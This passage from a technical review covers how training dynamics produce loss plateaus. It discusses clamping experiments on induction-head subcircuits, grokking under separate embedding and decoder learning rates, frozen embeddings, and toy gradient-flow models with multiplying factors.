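| 3v, 5 (copy) | 1, 2, 3qk, 4 | A short plateau, then a phase change lasting about 50,000 |
| 1, 2, 3v, 5 | 3qk, 4 | Close to exponential |

(Singh and colleagues give these durations in iterations. A standard run covered a million sequences in batches of 32, or about 31,000 training steps, so the counts must refer to sequences.)

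They read a remaining phase change as a sign that the steps left to learn still contain parts that depend on each other. An exponential curve, which falls fastest at the start, suggests that no such parts remain. Copying passes this test when it trains alone. The match does not, but it comes close once the first layer is also supplied. This gives three subcircuits:

- the previous-token layer (steps 1 and 2)
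- the query-key match (steps 3qk and 4)
- the copy (steps 3v and 5)

Researchers had already suspected that the first two depend on each other. The finding about copying was new, since most earlier work had treated it as easy.

Providing previous-token attention (step 1) from the start made almost no difference. This is surprising because people often use that attention to track the growth of an induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues had sped up learning by blending each token's key with the key before it, but that change supplies more than attention. It also copies the preceding token and puts the result in the key.

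Clamping several first-layer heads to attend to the preceding position had little effect, but clamping all eight slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some first-layer heads normally help with label copying. This is supported by their tests on the trained network, in which they removed first-layer heads but kept the second layer's attention patterns fixed. Accuracy was still 99.85% without the three previous-token heads but fell to 34% without the other five. Those five heads evidently prepare the values that the induction heads copy, and a head that always attends to the preceding position can't do this, though Singh and colleagues didn't pursue the question further.

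The main results on the subcircuits held across five initialization seeds. The grouping is still partly a judgement about the shapes of curves. No run left only steps 1 and 2 to be learned, so the evidence that they form a single unit is indirect and the conclusion is uncertain. Such a run would be awkward to build, because a ready-made matcher would have to be designed in advance to fit the directions in which the first layer will write.

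In the run with steps 1, 2, 3v and 5 clamped, the first layer and the output can't help learn the match. The second layer's query and key weights have to learn most of it, perhaps with help from the weights that bring the images into the network, and they learn it quickly. Query and key weights can therefore learn matching when the other parts are ready. But other weights can learn it when the query and key weights are frozen, since an induction circuit formed around random query and key weights in Frozen-QK.

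### A toy model with three factors

Why would three parts that learn quickly alone learn slowly together? Singh and colleagues illustrate this with three vectors that training must adjust until their product matches a target:

$$L = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j,k}\big(a_i^{*} b_j^{*} c_k^{*} - a_i b_j c_k\big)^2$$

The starred values are the targets. Each vector stands for a subcircuit, and the vectors are multiplied so that none is useful unless the other two work.

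A version with single numbers is easy to work through. It is only an illustration, and nothing in it comes from measurements of a network. Let the target be 1, and let each factor move steadily downhill on the loss:

$$L = \tfrac12\,(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

The speed of $a$ is proportional to $bc$, so $a$ hardly moves while $b$ and $c$ are small. If all the free factors start at the same value $x$, they stay equal, and clamping the others at 1 gives three cases:

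$$\text{None clamped: } \frac{dx}{dt} = x^2(1-x^3) \qquad \text{One clamped: } \frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x^2) \qquad \text{Two clamped: } \frac{dx}{dt} = 1-x$$

Integrating these equations gives the time each free factor takes to reach 0.5.

| Starting value | None clamped | One clamped | Two clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 4.1 | 0.68 |

When two factors are clamped, the third approaches its target exponentially from the start, whereas with none clamped the loss plateaus and then drops. If the unclamped factors all start at 0.1, the loss takes 8.1 units of time to fall from 0.499 to 0.383, then only one more unit to fall to 0.125. A smaller starting value makes this plateau much longer but has little effect when two factors are clamped.

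The plateau comes from a saddle point at $a=b=c=0$, where the slope is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Moving all three factors from zero to a small value $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss by about $\varepsilon^3$. With two factors, the loss falls by about $\varepsilon^2$, which is larger, so the saddle is easier to leave. Singh and colleagues prove the equivalent result for vectors.

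The toy model also suggests that a loss curve can be smooth, with no plateau, even when several parts are being learned, if those parts start out large enough. Three factors that start at 0.5 bring their product to 0.5 in about 1.0 units of time, compared with 9.1 when they start at 0.1. Copying a label, for instance, had a smooth loss curve even though it depends on the product of the value weights, the output weights and the unembedding.

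### More characters delay the match, more labels delay the copy

If the subcircuits are real, different changes to the data should slow different ones. Singh and colleagues increased the number of characters in one set of runs and the number of labels in another. Without clamps, both delayed the phase change, and the loss curves did not show that the causes differed.

When the match and the copy each trained alone, with the other clamped, adding characters made only the match slower to learn, while adding labels made only the copy much harder. This makes sense because more characters require a more precise comparison and more labels require a more precise copy. Clamping only the first layer was less informative, because the rest of the circuit then slowed down in both sets of runs, as the full network had.

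This is probably the best evidence for treating the match and the copy as separate parts, since it doesn't depend on deciding whether a curve looks exponential. But it was slightly less consistent across seeds than the main results, and in some ordinary runs the network learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10. Singh and colleagues didn't test how the previous-token layer alone responds to the same changes. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they didn't test this in language models.

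### Clamping compared with progress measures

Researchers can use a progress measure to study a similar question without any new training. They give each checkpoint from an ordinary run a perfect version of some step and measure the loss, which produces a curve over training. The free parts of these checkpoints have trained alongside the imperfect step, whereas in a clamped run they train alongside the perfect version from the start.

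In the toy model's ordinary run from 0.1, the factor $a$ has reached only 0.2 by time 5, because $b$ and $c$ are just as small. In the clamped run, $a$ is above 0.99 by then. Setting $b$ and $c$ to 1 at time 5 of the ordinary run gives a loss of 0.32. This progress measure correctly shows how far $a$ has got, but it doesn't show that the delay comes from all three factors being small together, rather than from $a$ alone.

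Singh and colleagues found the same contrast in the transformer. They made one progress measure by perfecting the previous-token attention at every checkpoint, and another by perfecting the induction head's attention. The second measure, which tracks copying, improved earlier, so copying was correctly ranked as the easier part. But both measures had a phase change, while in the matching clamped runs the curve had one only when previous-token attention was supplied, and the curve for copying was smooth.

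*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) tracks attention scores for every head in a small transformer that learns to match and copy random vectors. Around step 200, the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads, just as the loss dropped. Here too, the scores don't show which kind of head was delaying the other.

Some progress measures rise gradually, though. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) tracked one such measure, the share of attention that falls on the positions needed for the answer. It had already increased noticeably while the loss was still almost flat.

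Progress measures take less compute per step and need only saved checkpoints, which makes them practical for large models whose training data is not public. Clamping takes about three times as much compute per iteration because it needs backward passes as well as forward ones. It can still take less compute overall if the clamped network learns in far fewer steps, as happened for Singh and colleagues, whose clamped runs took less total time than a standard run.

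### Learning from a start at exactly zero

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a similar division into three parts mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They studied a simplified transformer with two layers of one head each. Each head appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, which keeps information from different sources separate and makes routing much easier. The task is again to give the label of a repeated item, but the items, labels and positions are random vectors, and a sequence contains $N$ item-label pairs.

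Suppose that all weights start at zero, that the data favour no particular direction, and that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can then change only 19 independent quantities, however large the network is. In experiments, three of these came to dominate:

- how strongly each label attends to the item before it
- how strongly the final item matches the item that a label has retrieved
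- how strongly the network copies the retrieved label to its output

These correspond closely to the three subcircuits. When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 quantities at zero, the induction head formed in much the same way but slightly sooner.

The three-factor toy model doesn't explain how the simplified transformer learns from a zero start. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at exactly zero, their gradients are zero and they never change. The simplified transformer also starts at zero, but it learns because its untrained attention spreads evenly over the sequence and returns an average of everything there, including the correct label. Copying that average to the output lowers the loss a little, so copying can begin before either attention step works.

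Once the model has learned the copy, attending to the right label becomes useful. The untrained first layer already mixes a little of each item into its label, which gives a weak signal for finding the right one. The model therefore learns the match next and previous-token attention last. Muşat and colleagues prove this order for orthogonal vectors when only the three quantities are trainable and the answer is always in the last pair. The copy takes time proportional to $N$ to learn, and the other two take time proportional to $N^2$.

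The network of Singh and colleagues may behave similarly. During its plateau, it gives equal probability to the two labels in the sequence, so it must already be passing some information about those labels to the output. Copying was also easier than the rest by their progress measure. The toy model captures how the parts delay each other, but it probably exaggerates how alike they are.

### Steering attention on other tasks

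Other researchers have since intervened on attention during training in tasks that don't involve induction heads. Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer with a single head to add each number in a list to the one before it, modulo 17. From a chosen training step onward, they multiplied the attention on the relevant positions by a constant, which biases the attention pattern without fixing it. A constant of 10 shortened the plateau, and constants of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened it.

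They also transplanted weights from a finished run. When they froze the embeddings and the query and key weights at their finished values, the remaining layers learned without a noticeable plateau. The plateau remained when they transplanted only the feed-forward weights, or only the embeddings and output layer. The last result shows that the embeddings alone did not remove the plateau in the first case.

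*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar effect on two other tasks, a linear map and a cellular automaton. In one setting, the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased every head's attention scores towards the correct pattern, the model learned the task in under 1,000 steps, and the loss no longer dropped abruptly.

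These results agree with the match clamp, which also removed the plateau by making a head attend to the answer. They are also compatible with the previous-token clamp's failure to help. In the induction task, attending to the preceding position gives the network nothing it can output directly, and the second layer still has to find the answer. How much an attention pattern helps presumably depends on how much of the remaining work it removes.

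### A strategy that helps its own rival

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a network that can solve its task in two ways. The data has 12,800 characters with 20 images each, and each character now keeps the same label throughout training. Every sequence still contains a pair with the same character as the query, so the network can either copy the label from that pair, as an induction circuit does, or memorize each character's label.

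Earlier work had found that networks trained on such data first learn to use the sequence and later lose that ability. In the 2025 experiments, the network switched to a mixed strategy in which it stored the character's label in its weights but could output that label only if it also appeared in the sequence. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. The second-layer heads hardly changed during the switch, and most of the change was in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position.

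Why does induction appear at all if constrained recall eventually replaces it? Constrained recall might need to develop from induction. To test this, the experimenters prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training. Induction never appeared, but constrained recall developed on nearly the usual schedule, so it doesn't need induction first.

Another possibility is that the random initial weights lie close to an induction circuit. Singh and colleagues identified the three first-layer heads that supported induction in the ordinary run, then trained again from the same initial weights with those heads switched off. The network still learned induction using other heads, only slightly later.

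They favour the explanation that constrained recall helps build the second-layer heads that induction needs. They tested this on data that only induction can solve, with labels shuffled in every sequence. From a random start, the network was stuck on a long plateau. When they fixed the second layer and the unembedding at their final values from the earlier run, it learned induction quickly. They call this clamping the weights, though in this report's terms it is a frozen transplant. If the new first layer started from the donor network's random initial values, some of the gain could come from a matched coding, as in their earlier comparison of seeds.

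The donor network had also gone through a period of induction, which might have left useful traces in its second layer. So they took weights from a network trained only on sequences that constrained recall can solve and induction can't. Weights taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training enabled induction, but earlier and later ones didn't. Presumably the second layer had learned too little before that period and had become too specialised after it. This is stronger evidence of cooperation, though only for part of training.

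The two strategies also compete. A network that had fully learned constrained recall did not develop induction when it was moved to data that allowed both strategies. Singh and colleagues call this combination of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

They extended the three-factor toy model to describe it. Induction needs the vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, while constrained recall needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer:

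$$L = \Big(\|a^{*}\!\otimes b^{*}\!\otimes c^{*} - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\Big)\,\|d^{*}\!\otimes b^{*}\!\otimes c^{*} - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The loss multiplies the two strategies' errors together, so a perfect version of either strategy could bring it to zero if $\mu$ were zero. A positive $\mu$ prevents induction alone from doing this. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, which compete for the first layer. Singh and colleagues gave $d$ 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each to make constrained recall slower to learn. In simulations, induction appeared first and then faded, as in the transformer, although with some random seeds the model never left its plateau.

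With $\mu$ set to zero, induction appeared and stayed, which led the experimenters to try changing the data. The character in the sequence and the final query had usually been different images, which makes matching harder for induction but not for constrained recall. When both were the same image, induction persisted in the small transformer. It also persisted until training ended in a 12-layer transformer with feed-forward layers, but that run is less conclusive because induction fades much more slowly in the larger network and had not disappeared completely even with different images.

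## Giving embeddings and later layers different learning rates

Separate learning rates are a milder intervention than clamping or freezing, because every component still learns. In the main experiment of this kind, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022, *Towards Understanding Grokking*) used one optimiser for a network's embeddings and another for the later layers, to find out when the network memorises its training sums and when it learns to add.

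### A toy model with two optimisers

The toy model gives each number a trainable vector, adds the vectors of two numbers and passes the result to a decoder, which is a small feed-forward network:

$$(a,b) \mapsto \mathrm{Dec}(E_a + E_b)$$

Since the model always adds the two vectors, training only has to find good vectors and a decoder that maps their sum to the correct target. The target for each total is a fixed random vector in the regression version and a class label in the classification version.

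The main task was addition of the numbers 0 to 9, without wrapping round. If $a+b$ and $b+a$ count as one example, there are 55 sums. The network was trained on 45 of them and tested on the other 10. Each number's vector had a single entry, so the embedding table was ten points on a line. The table was trained using Adam, without weight decay, at a learning rate between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$. The decoder was trained using AdamW, which adds weight decay, at a rate in the same range.

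Liu and colleagues sorted the runs into four phases:

| Phase | 90% training accuracy within 100,000 steps | 90% test accuracy within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

These are cut-offs in time. A run in the memorisation phase had not generalised by step 100,000, but it might have done so later.

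### Fast decoders memorise

In the regression version, Liu and colleagues varied both learning rates. With a fast decoder and slow embeddings, the network memorised the training sums. With fast embeddings and a very slow decoder, it generalised late because the decoder took so long to train. Results were best when the embeddings learned somewhat faster than the decoder.

Only that diagram varies both learning rates. Three others fix the embedding rate at $10^{-3}$ and vary the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. They cover the two versions of addition and a task on combining permutations of three objects, with 24 of the 36 combinations used for training. All four phases appear in each diagram. When the decoder's learning rate was high, the model memorised the training data if weight decay was weak and failed to fit it if weight decay was strong. Grokking lay between comprehension and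 memorisation, which led Liu and colleagues to regard it as a symptom of badly chosen settings.

The three diagrams with a fixed embedding rate are harder to interpret because lowering the decoder's learning rate slows both the decoder relative to the embeddings and the network as a whole. AdamW as usually implemented also multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, so a lower rate makes the decoder's weights decay more slowly. The diagram in which both rates vary can at least separate relative speed from overall speed, because raising both rates by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged.

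### Why 6 + 8 can teach a network 5 + 9

Suppose the training sums include $6+8$ but not $5+9$, and the embeddings satisfy

$$E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8$$

The decoder then receives the same input for both sums, so if it has learned to output 14 for $6+8$, it must also output 14 for $5+9$. Liu and colleagues call such a set of four numbers a parallelogram, because in two dimensions their embeddings form the corners of one. When embeddings are evenly spaced, $E_k = u + kv$, any two pairs of numbers with the same sum form a parallelogram.

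The training sums can also imply parallelograms that they don't contain. Take the numbers 0 to 5. If the network trains on $0+4$ and $1+3$, which have the same total, an ideal network makes $E_0+E_4$ equal to $E_1+E_3$. Training on $1+5$ and $2+4$ does the same for $E_1+E_5$ and $E_2+E_4$. Adding these two equations and cancelling gives

$$E_0 + E_5 = E_2 + E_3$$

so a network that has seen $0+5$ can now answer $2+3$. With three more sums, $0+2$, $1+1$ and $3+3$, the only possible arrangement is an evenly spaced line. That makes seven sums out of 21. (Liu and colleagues count eight, but their list contains $2+4$ twice.) The decoder still needs to have seen at least one example of each total.

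This argument assumes that the decoder gives different outputs for different inputs. Real decoders don't always do this, and trained networks formed fewer parallelograms than the ideal network. Even so, the parallelograms in a trained one-dimensional table predicted the network's accuracy well. Liu and colleagues don't expect them to predict it as well in higher dimensions, where a decoder can ignore the directions in which the vectors are badly arranged.

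They also compared two pairs of learning rates on the numbers 0 to 3. When the embeddings learned at $10^{-2}$ and the decoder at $10^{-3}$, the trained embeddings contained more parallelograms than when the rates were swapped. This links the learning rates to the structure of the embeddings as well as to accuracy.

### The effective loss and the 40% threshold

To predict how the embeddings move, Liu and colleagues replaced the true loss with a simpler one that leaves out the decoder:

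$$\ell_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{Z_0\,|P_0(D)|}\sum_{(i,j,m,n)\in P_0(D)} |E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n|^2, \qquad Z_0 = \sum_k |E_k|^2$$

$P_0(D)$ contains every parallelogram whose two sums are both in the training set $D$. The effective loss falls as these parallelograms close. Dividing by $Z_0$ prevents the embeddings from reducing the loss just by shrinking towards zero.

Whether this loss leads to an evenly spaced line depends on the number of training sums, because with too few, other arrangements also bring the loss to zero. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts a sharp change when about 40% of the sums, or 22 of the 55, are in the training set, and trained networks showed a change at about the same fraction. The experiments on learning rates used 82% of the sums, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why fast decoders memorised.

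The theory also predicts how long the line takes to form. The number of steps is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_3\,\eta_E}$$

where $\eta_E$ is the embedding learning rate and $\lambda_3$ measures how strongly the training sums correct the most persistent irregularity in the spacing. Halving the embedding rate should therefore double the time. More training data usually makes $\lambda_3$ larger, which agrees with the finding of Power and colleagues that grokking comes sooner with more data. The predicted times followed the same trend as those of real networks but didn't match them exactly.

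A linear decoder shows where the effective loss comes from. Let $r = E_i+E_j$ and $r' = E_m+E_n$ be the inputs for two training sums with the same target $y$, and let the decoder compute $Ar+b$. If $r$ and $r'$ can move freely, gradient descent on the squared error gives

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\eta_E A^{\top}(Ar+b-y), \qquad \frac{d(r-r')}{dt} = -\eta_E A^{\top}A\,(r-r')$$

The target cancels in the second equation, leaving an attraction between the two inputs with strength proportional to the embedding learning rate.

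This also suggests why a fast decoder memorises. A flexible, non-linear decoder can learn the right output at $r$ and at $r'$ separately while the two are still far apart. The error is then zero, so the embeddings get no more gradient, and without weight decay they stop moving. The effective theory can't predict the decoder learning rate at which memorisation begins, because its derivation assumes that the decoder hardly changes.

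### From the toy model to a transformer

Liu and colleagues then trained a transformer with 256-dimensional embeddings on addition modulo 53. The transformer grokked when every component had the same optimiser settings. Its embeddings showed no visible structure while it was memorising, then formed a circle as it began to generalise.

In separate runs, Liu and colleagues kept the embedding learning rate at $10^{-3}$, without weight decay, and varied the learning rate and weight decay of the other layers. Moderate weight decay made the transformer generalise much earlier, although it had not helped in the toy model. They suggest that the transformer's much longer embedding vectors explain the difference. Strong dropout, which switches off random activations during training, reduced the time to generalise to under 1,000 steps and eliminated grokking.

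These results are evidence that restraining the later layers helps. They are weaker evidence about relative learning rates, because the learning rate of the transformer's embeddings never changed.

An experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, complicates the account further. Liu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on only 1,000 images, with enlarged starting weights to induce grokking. They treated the last layer as the decoder, varied its learning rate and weight decay, and lowered the test accuracy that counted as generalisation to 60%. The network memorised when both settings were low, so a slow last layer did not prevent memorisation. The decoder in this network is a single linear layer, and the layers before it can memorise images by themselves. The toy model's rule probably depends on the decoder being the part that can memorise.

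### One learning rate for the whole network

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) reports 108 runs from February 2026 in which all components shared one learning rate. The runs cover six learning rates from $3\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$, six operations modulo 97 and three random seeds. The network was a two-layer transformer with about 290,000 weights, trained on half of all pairs with a weight decay of 1.

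The models grokked $a+b$, $a-b$, $a\times b$ and $a^2+b^2$ at every rate, but never grokked $a^2+ab+b^2$ or $a^3+ab$. Only the speed changed, as the average time to 90% test accuracy fell from about 136,000 steps at the lowest rate to about 200 at the highest.

This doesn't contradict the toy model. Changing the global learning rate scales the speed of every component by the same factor, and with AdamW it usually scales the weight decay by that factor too. As long as the steps are small, the network should follow nearly the same path at a different speed. The scan therefore didn't test the ratio between the learning rates of the embeddings and later layers. Faster embeddings might still help with the two operations that failed, though those operations may just be hard. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) notes that networks readily grok some modular polynomials and fail to generalise on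 others.

Xu's times show a weakness in the four phases. By the thresholds of Liu and colleagues, the average run at the lowest rate would count as memorisation, because it took more than 100,000 steps to generalise. The average run at the highest rate would count as comprehension, even though the relative learning rates are the same in both. A map of the phases therefore mixes the balance between components with the overall speed of training, and a longer time limit would move the boundary of the memorisation phase.

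### Slow embeddings under a perfect readout

A network can still generalise when its decoder learns infinitely fast. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, simulated this with a two-layer network whose output layer was always the best possible one for the current embeddings. The task was addition modulo 37. The network had 512 hidden neurons for about 492 training pairs, so the output layer could fit all the pairs exactly from the start.

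This network generalised, although the toy model's rule predicts that it should only memorise. Its accuracy on unseen pairs was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps, but it reached 100% after about 2,000 steps, and its embeddings formed circles. This happened in five runs from different random starts, with zero training loss throughout.

Weight decay drives the change. When the training loss is zero, the only cost left is the size of the weights:

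$$R(E) = \lambda\big(\|E\|^2 + \|W^{*}(E)\|^2\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and $W^{*}(E)$ is the smallest output layer that fits the training pairs exactly. A badly arranged embedding table requires a large output layer, because similar inputs must produce very different answers. Moving the embeddings towards a circle allows the output layer to shrink, so the embeddings keep improving after the error signal has vanished.

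Weight decay on the embeddings alone may not be enough, since it made little difference in Liu and colleagues' toy model. In Musat's network, the useful pressure on the embeddings probably comes from the output layer, whose weights are always the smallest that work. Without that constraint, a fast decoder can memorise with large weights, which leaves nothing pushing the embeddings to change.

Musat simulated the predicted movement of the embeddings instead of training the network in the usual way. The simulated updates leave out the factor $\lambda$. In a real network with weaker weight decay, the movement that took 2,000 simulated steps would take proportionally longer, so a run with a fixed limit could easily stop too soon and look like permanent memorisation.

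### Embeddings that learn ten times faster

AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) tested the toy model's rule in practice in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*. They trained feed-forward networks on arithmetic modulo 97, using embedding vectors with 128 entries and Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 for all weights. When they multiplied the embedding rate by 10, the networks generalised considerably sooner on all four tasks. With much smaller multipliers, the embeddings lagged behind the other weights, and with much larger ones, training became unstable.

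They offer a formula for the embedding rate, where $E$ is the embedding table, $W$ is the first weight matrix after it and $c$ is a constant:

$$\eta_E = c\,\eta_W \times \frac{s_E}{s_W} \times \frac{f_W}{f_E}$$

The first fraction compares the largest singular values of the two matrices, $s_E$ and $s_W$, which measure how much each can stretch a vector. Because the network multiplies $E$ by $W$, the gradient for each matrix is proportional to the size of the other. $E$ usually starts larger, so $W$ gets the larger gradients. The second fraction compares how often the two matrices are updated. Every batch updates $W$, but a number's embedding gets a gradient only from batches that contain that number.

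Neither part of the formula explains the speed-up well. The comparison used batches of 512 sums, so each batch contained 1,024 numbers, an average of more than ten appearances for each of the 97 possible numbers. Almost every number therefore appears in every batch, and $f_W/f_E$ is close to 1. In a batch of 64, a given number would be missing about a quarter of the time. The argument about gradient sizes applies to plain gradient descent, but Adam's rescaling largely cancels such differences.

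Some of the benefit may come simply from faster training, since raising every rate also led to earlier generalisation in Xu's scan. Raising only $\eta_W$ by a factor of 10, or raising both rates together, would show whether the benefit is specific to raising the embedding rate. The result is still consistent with the toy model, in which embeddings should learn somewhat faster than the later layers.

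AlquBoj and colleagues also found that starting the embeddings at small values helped, as Liu and colleagues had found in the toy model. Changing the scale of the starting weights can have the same effect as changing the learning rate, as the next section explains.

### Embeddings that never learn

Setting the embedding learning rate to zero is the extreme case of slow embeddings. Salah and Yevick (2025) tried this on addition modulo 53 in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*. Their network concatenates the two numbers' embeddings and passes them through a hidden layer of 256 neurons. They report that grokking "is suppressed" when the embeddings never update. They give this result in a single sentence, without a training curve, so it isn't clear whether the network never grokked or only grokked later.

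AlquBoj and colleagues also tried frozen embeddings and report that training converged slowly rather than failing. Many networks grok without a trainable embedding table. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov trained a two-layer network on one-hot inputs, with one fixed coordinate per number. The network grokked with several optimisers, with or without regularisation such as weight decay. The feed-forward network in the GrokTransfer experiments also grokked without a trainable embedding table. Salah and Yevick had also studied grokking in a network with no embedding layer, in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024).

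The first weight matrix explains how this is possible. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix picks out one row, so the matrix is itself a table with one trainable vector for each number. Gromov wrote down weights that solve modular addition exactly when each hidden neuron squares its input. In a solution of this kind, the first matrix contains waves. A neuron receives $\cos(wa+\varphi)$ from the first number and $\cos(wb+\psi)$ from the second, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/p$. Squaring their sum produces the term

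$$2\cos(wa+\varphi)\cos(wb+\psi) = \cos\big(w(a+b)+\varphi+\psi\big) + \cos\big(w(a-b)+\varphi-\psi\big)$$

The first part on the right depends only on $a+b$. The output layer can combine many neurons with different offsets $\varphi$ and $\psi$ so that this part remains and the rest cancels. The waves put the numbers on circles, as trained embeddings do.

Later work has found the same kind of structure in other networks, with some differences in shape. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes input weights that form square waves when the neurons use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In networks built by hand, square waves gave the best accuracy with ReLU, while smooth waves did so when the neurons squared their inputs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a two-layer network whose embedding can be either one-hot or trainable.

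A frozen random table can work in much the same way as one-hot inputs if its vectors are long enough. Consider one of the two input positions. Let $E$ be the frozen table, with one row for each of $p$ numbers, and let $W$ be the part of the first weight matrix that reads it. The hidden neurons receive the rows of $T = EW$, so $T$ acts as the table that matters. If the random vectors have at least $p$ entries, they are independent with probability 1, and some $W$ produces any $T$ whatever. Under plain gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$, training $W$ changes $T$ by

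$$\Delta T = -\eta\, E E^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial T}$$

With one-hot inputs, $EE^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so they make $EE^{\top}$ close to a multiple of the identity, and $T$ learns almost as it would from one-hot inputs. If the vectors have fewer than $p$ entries, $T$ cannot represent every table, and the network may be unable to form the circles it needs.

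AlquBoj and colleagues gave each of their 99 tokens (97 numbers and two symbols) a vector of 128 entries, so their frozen tables had room for any arrangement. This fits their report of slow learning. If Salah and Yevick's vectors had fewer than 53 entries, the lack of room could explain why grokking disappeared. If they had more, the cause must lie in the training, such as the optimiser or a run that ended too early.

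In a related example, Liu and colleagues viewed their transformer's untrained embeddings along the axes that mattered at the end of training and could already see much of the final structure. A set of 53 random vectors with 256 entries each will form almost any arrangement, including a circle, along some pair of axes. A later layer could in principle read the coordinates along those axes without any change to the embedding table.

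AlquBoj and colleagues concluded that embeddings cause grokking, because their networks without an embedding layer learned modular addition with no delay. But those networks received raw numbers, such as 3 and 14, instead of one-hot vectors. Raw numbers already have the right order and spacing for addition, and the same networks failed at modular multiplication. The comparison therefore shows that a suitable input code helps with addition, but not that grokking requires a separate trainable embedding table, and Gromov's network grokked without one.

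When only the embedding table is frozen, the first weight matrix can still learn to do what the table would have done. A stricter test would freeze both, or repeat the frozen-table experiment with vectors shorter and longer than $p$. If the account above is right, grokking should return once the frozen vectors are long enough.

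## Mathematical models of parts that learn at different speeds

Starting sizes and learning rates can have the same effect because a weight's gradient depends on the sizes of the weights that the network multiplies it by. This can be shown with a model of just two numbers, where $b$ stands for an early part of a network, such as the embeddings, $a$ stands for a later part, and training adjusts both until their product is 1. This is the three-factor toy model of Singh and colleagues with one factor removed and a separate learning rate for each remaining factor.

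### Two factors with two learning rates

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the loss and the two speeds are

$$L = \tfrac12(1-ab)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = r\,b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = s\,a\,(1-ab)$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the learning rates. Each factor moves at a speed proportional to the size of the other. Multiplying the first speed by $a/r$ and the second by $b/s$ makes them equal, so

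$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{a^2}{r}-\frac{b^2}{s}\right) = 0$$

The quantity in brackets keeps its starting value throughout training. Together with $ab=1$, it determines the final values of the two factors, so the learning rates affect the final weights as well as the training time.

To trade rates for starting sizes, define

$$A = \left(\frac{s}{r}\right)^{1/4} a, \qquad B = \left(\frac{r}{s}\right)^{1/4} b$$

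The product is unchanged, since $AB = ab$, and substituting gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \sqrt{rs}\;B\,(1-AB), \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = \sqrt{rs}\;A\,(1-AB)$$

The rescaled factors $a/2$ and $2b$ learn at the same rate, so training $a$ 16 times as fast as $b$ is the same as training both at one rate after halving the starting value of $a$ and doubling that of $b$.

The table gives a more extreme case, with a rate ratio of 10,000.

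| Rates of $a$ and $b$ | Start of $a$ and $b$ | End of $a$ and $b$ | Time until $ab = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 2.30 |
| 100 and 0.01 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 7.86 and 0.127 | 0.59 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 1 | 0.786 and 1.27 | 0.59 |

The second and third rows are the same run in different units. Dividing $a$ by 10 and multiplying $b$ by 10 turns one into the other at every moment.

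This works because only the product $ab$ matters. The same holds for two linear layers in a row, and for two layers with a ReLU between them, since doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron doubles its output. Weight decay breaks the equivalence. With equal learning rates $r$ and a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$, the difference $a^2-b^2$ shrinks like $e^{-2\lambda r t}$, so an initial difference in size gradually disappears, whereas a difference in learning rates remains.

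The rule fails under Adam for another reason. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a larger $b$ no longer makes $a$ move faster. While the gradients keep their signs and change slowly, $a$ moves at speed $r$ and $b$ at speed $s$, and the quantity above is no longer conserved. Without Adam's small stabilising constant and weight decay, unequal rates are equivalent to changing the starting sizes by a factor of $(r/s)^{1/2}$ instead of $(r/s)^{1/4}$. For example, a rate ratio of 16 corresponds to starting $a$ at a quarter of its size and $b$ at four times its size.

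The direction is the same under both optimisers, which may explain why AlquBoj and colleagues, who used Adam, found that training the embeddings faster and starting them smaller both helped. The two changes aren't identical, because shrinking the embeddings also shrinks the network's initial outputs unless the next layer starts correspondingly larger.

### Lazy and rich learning

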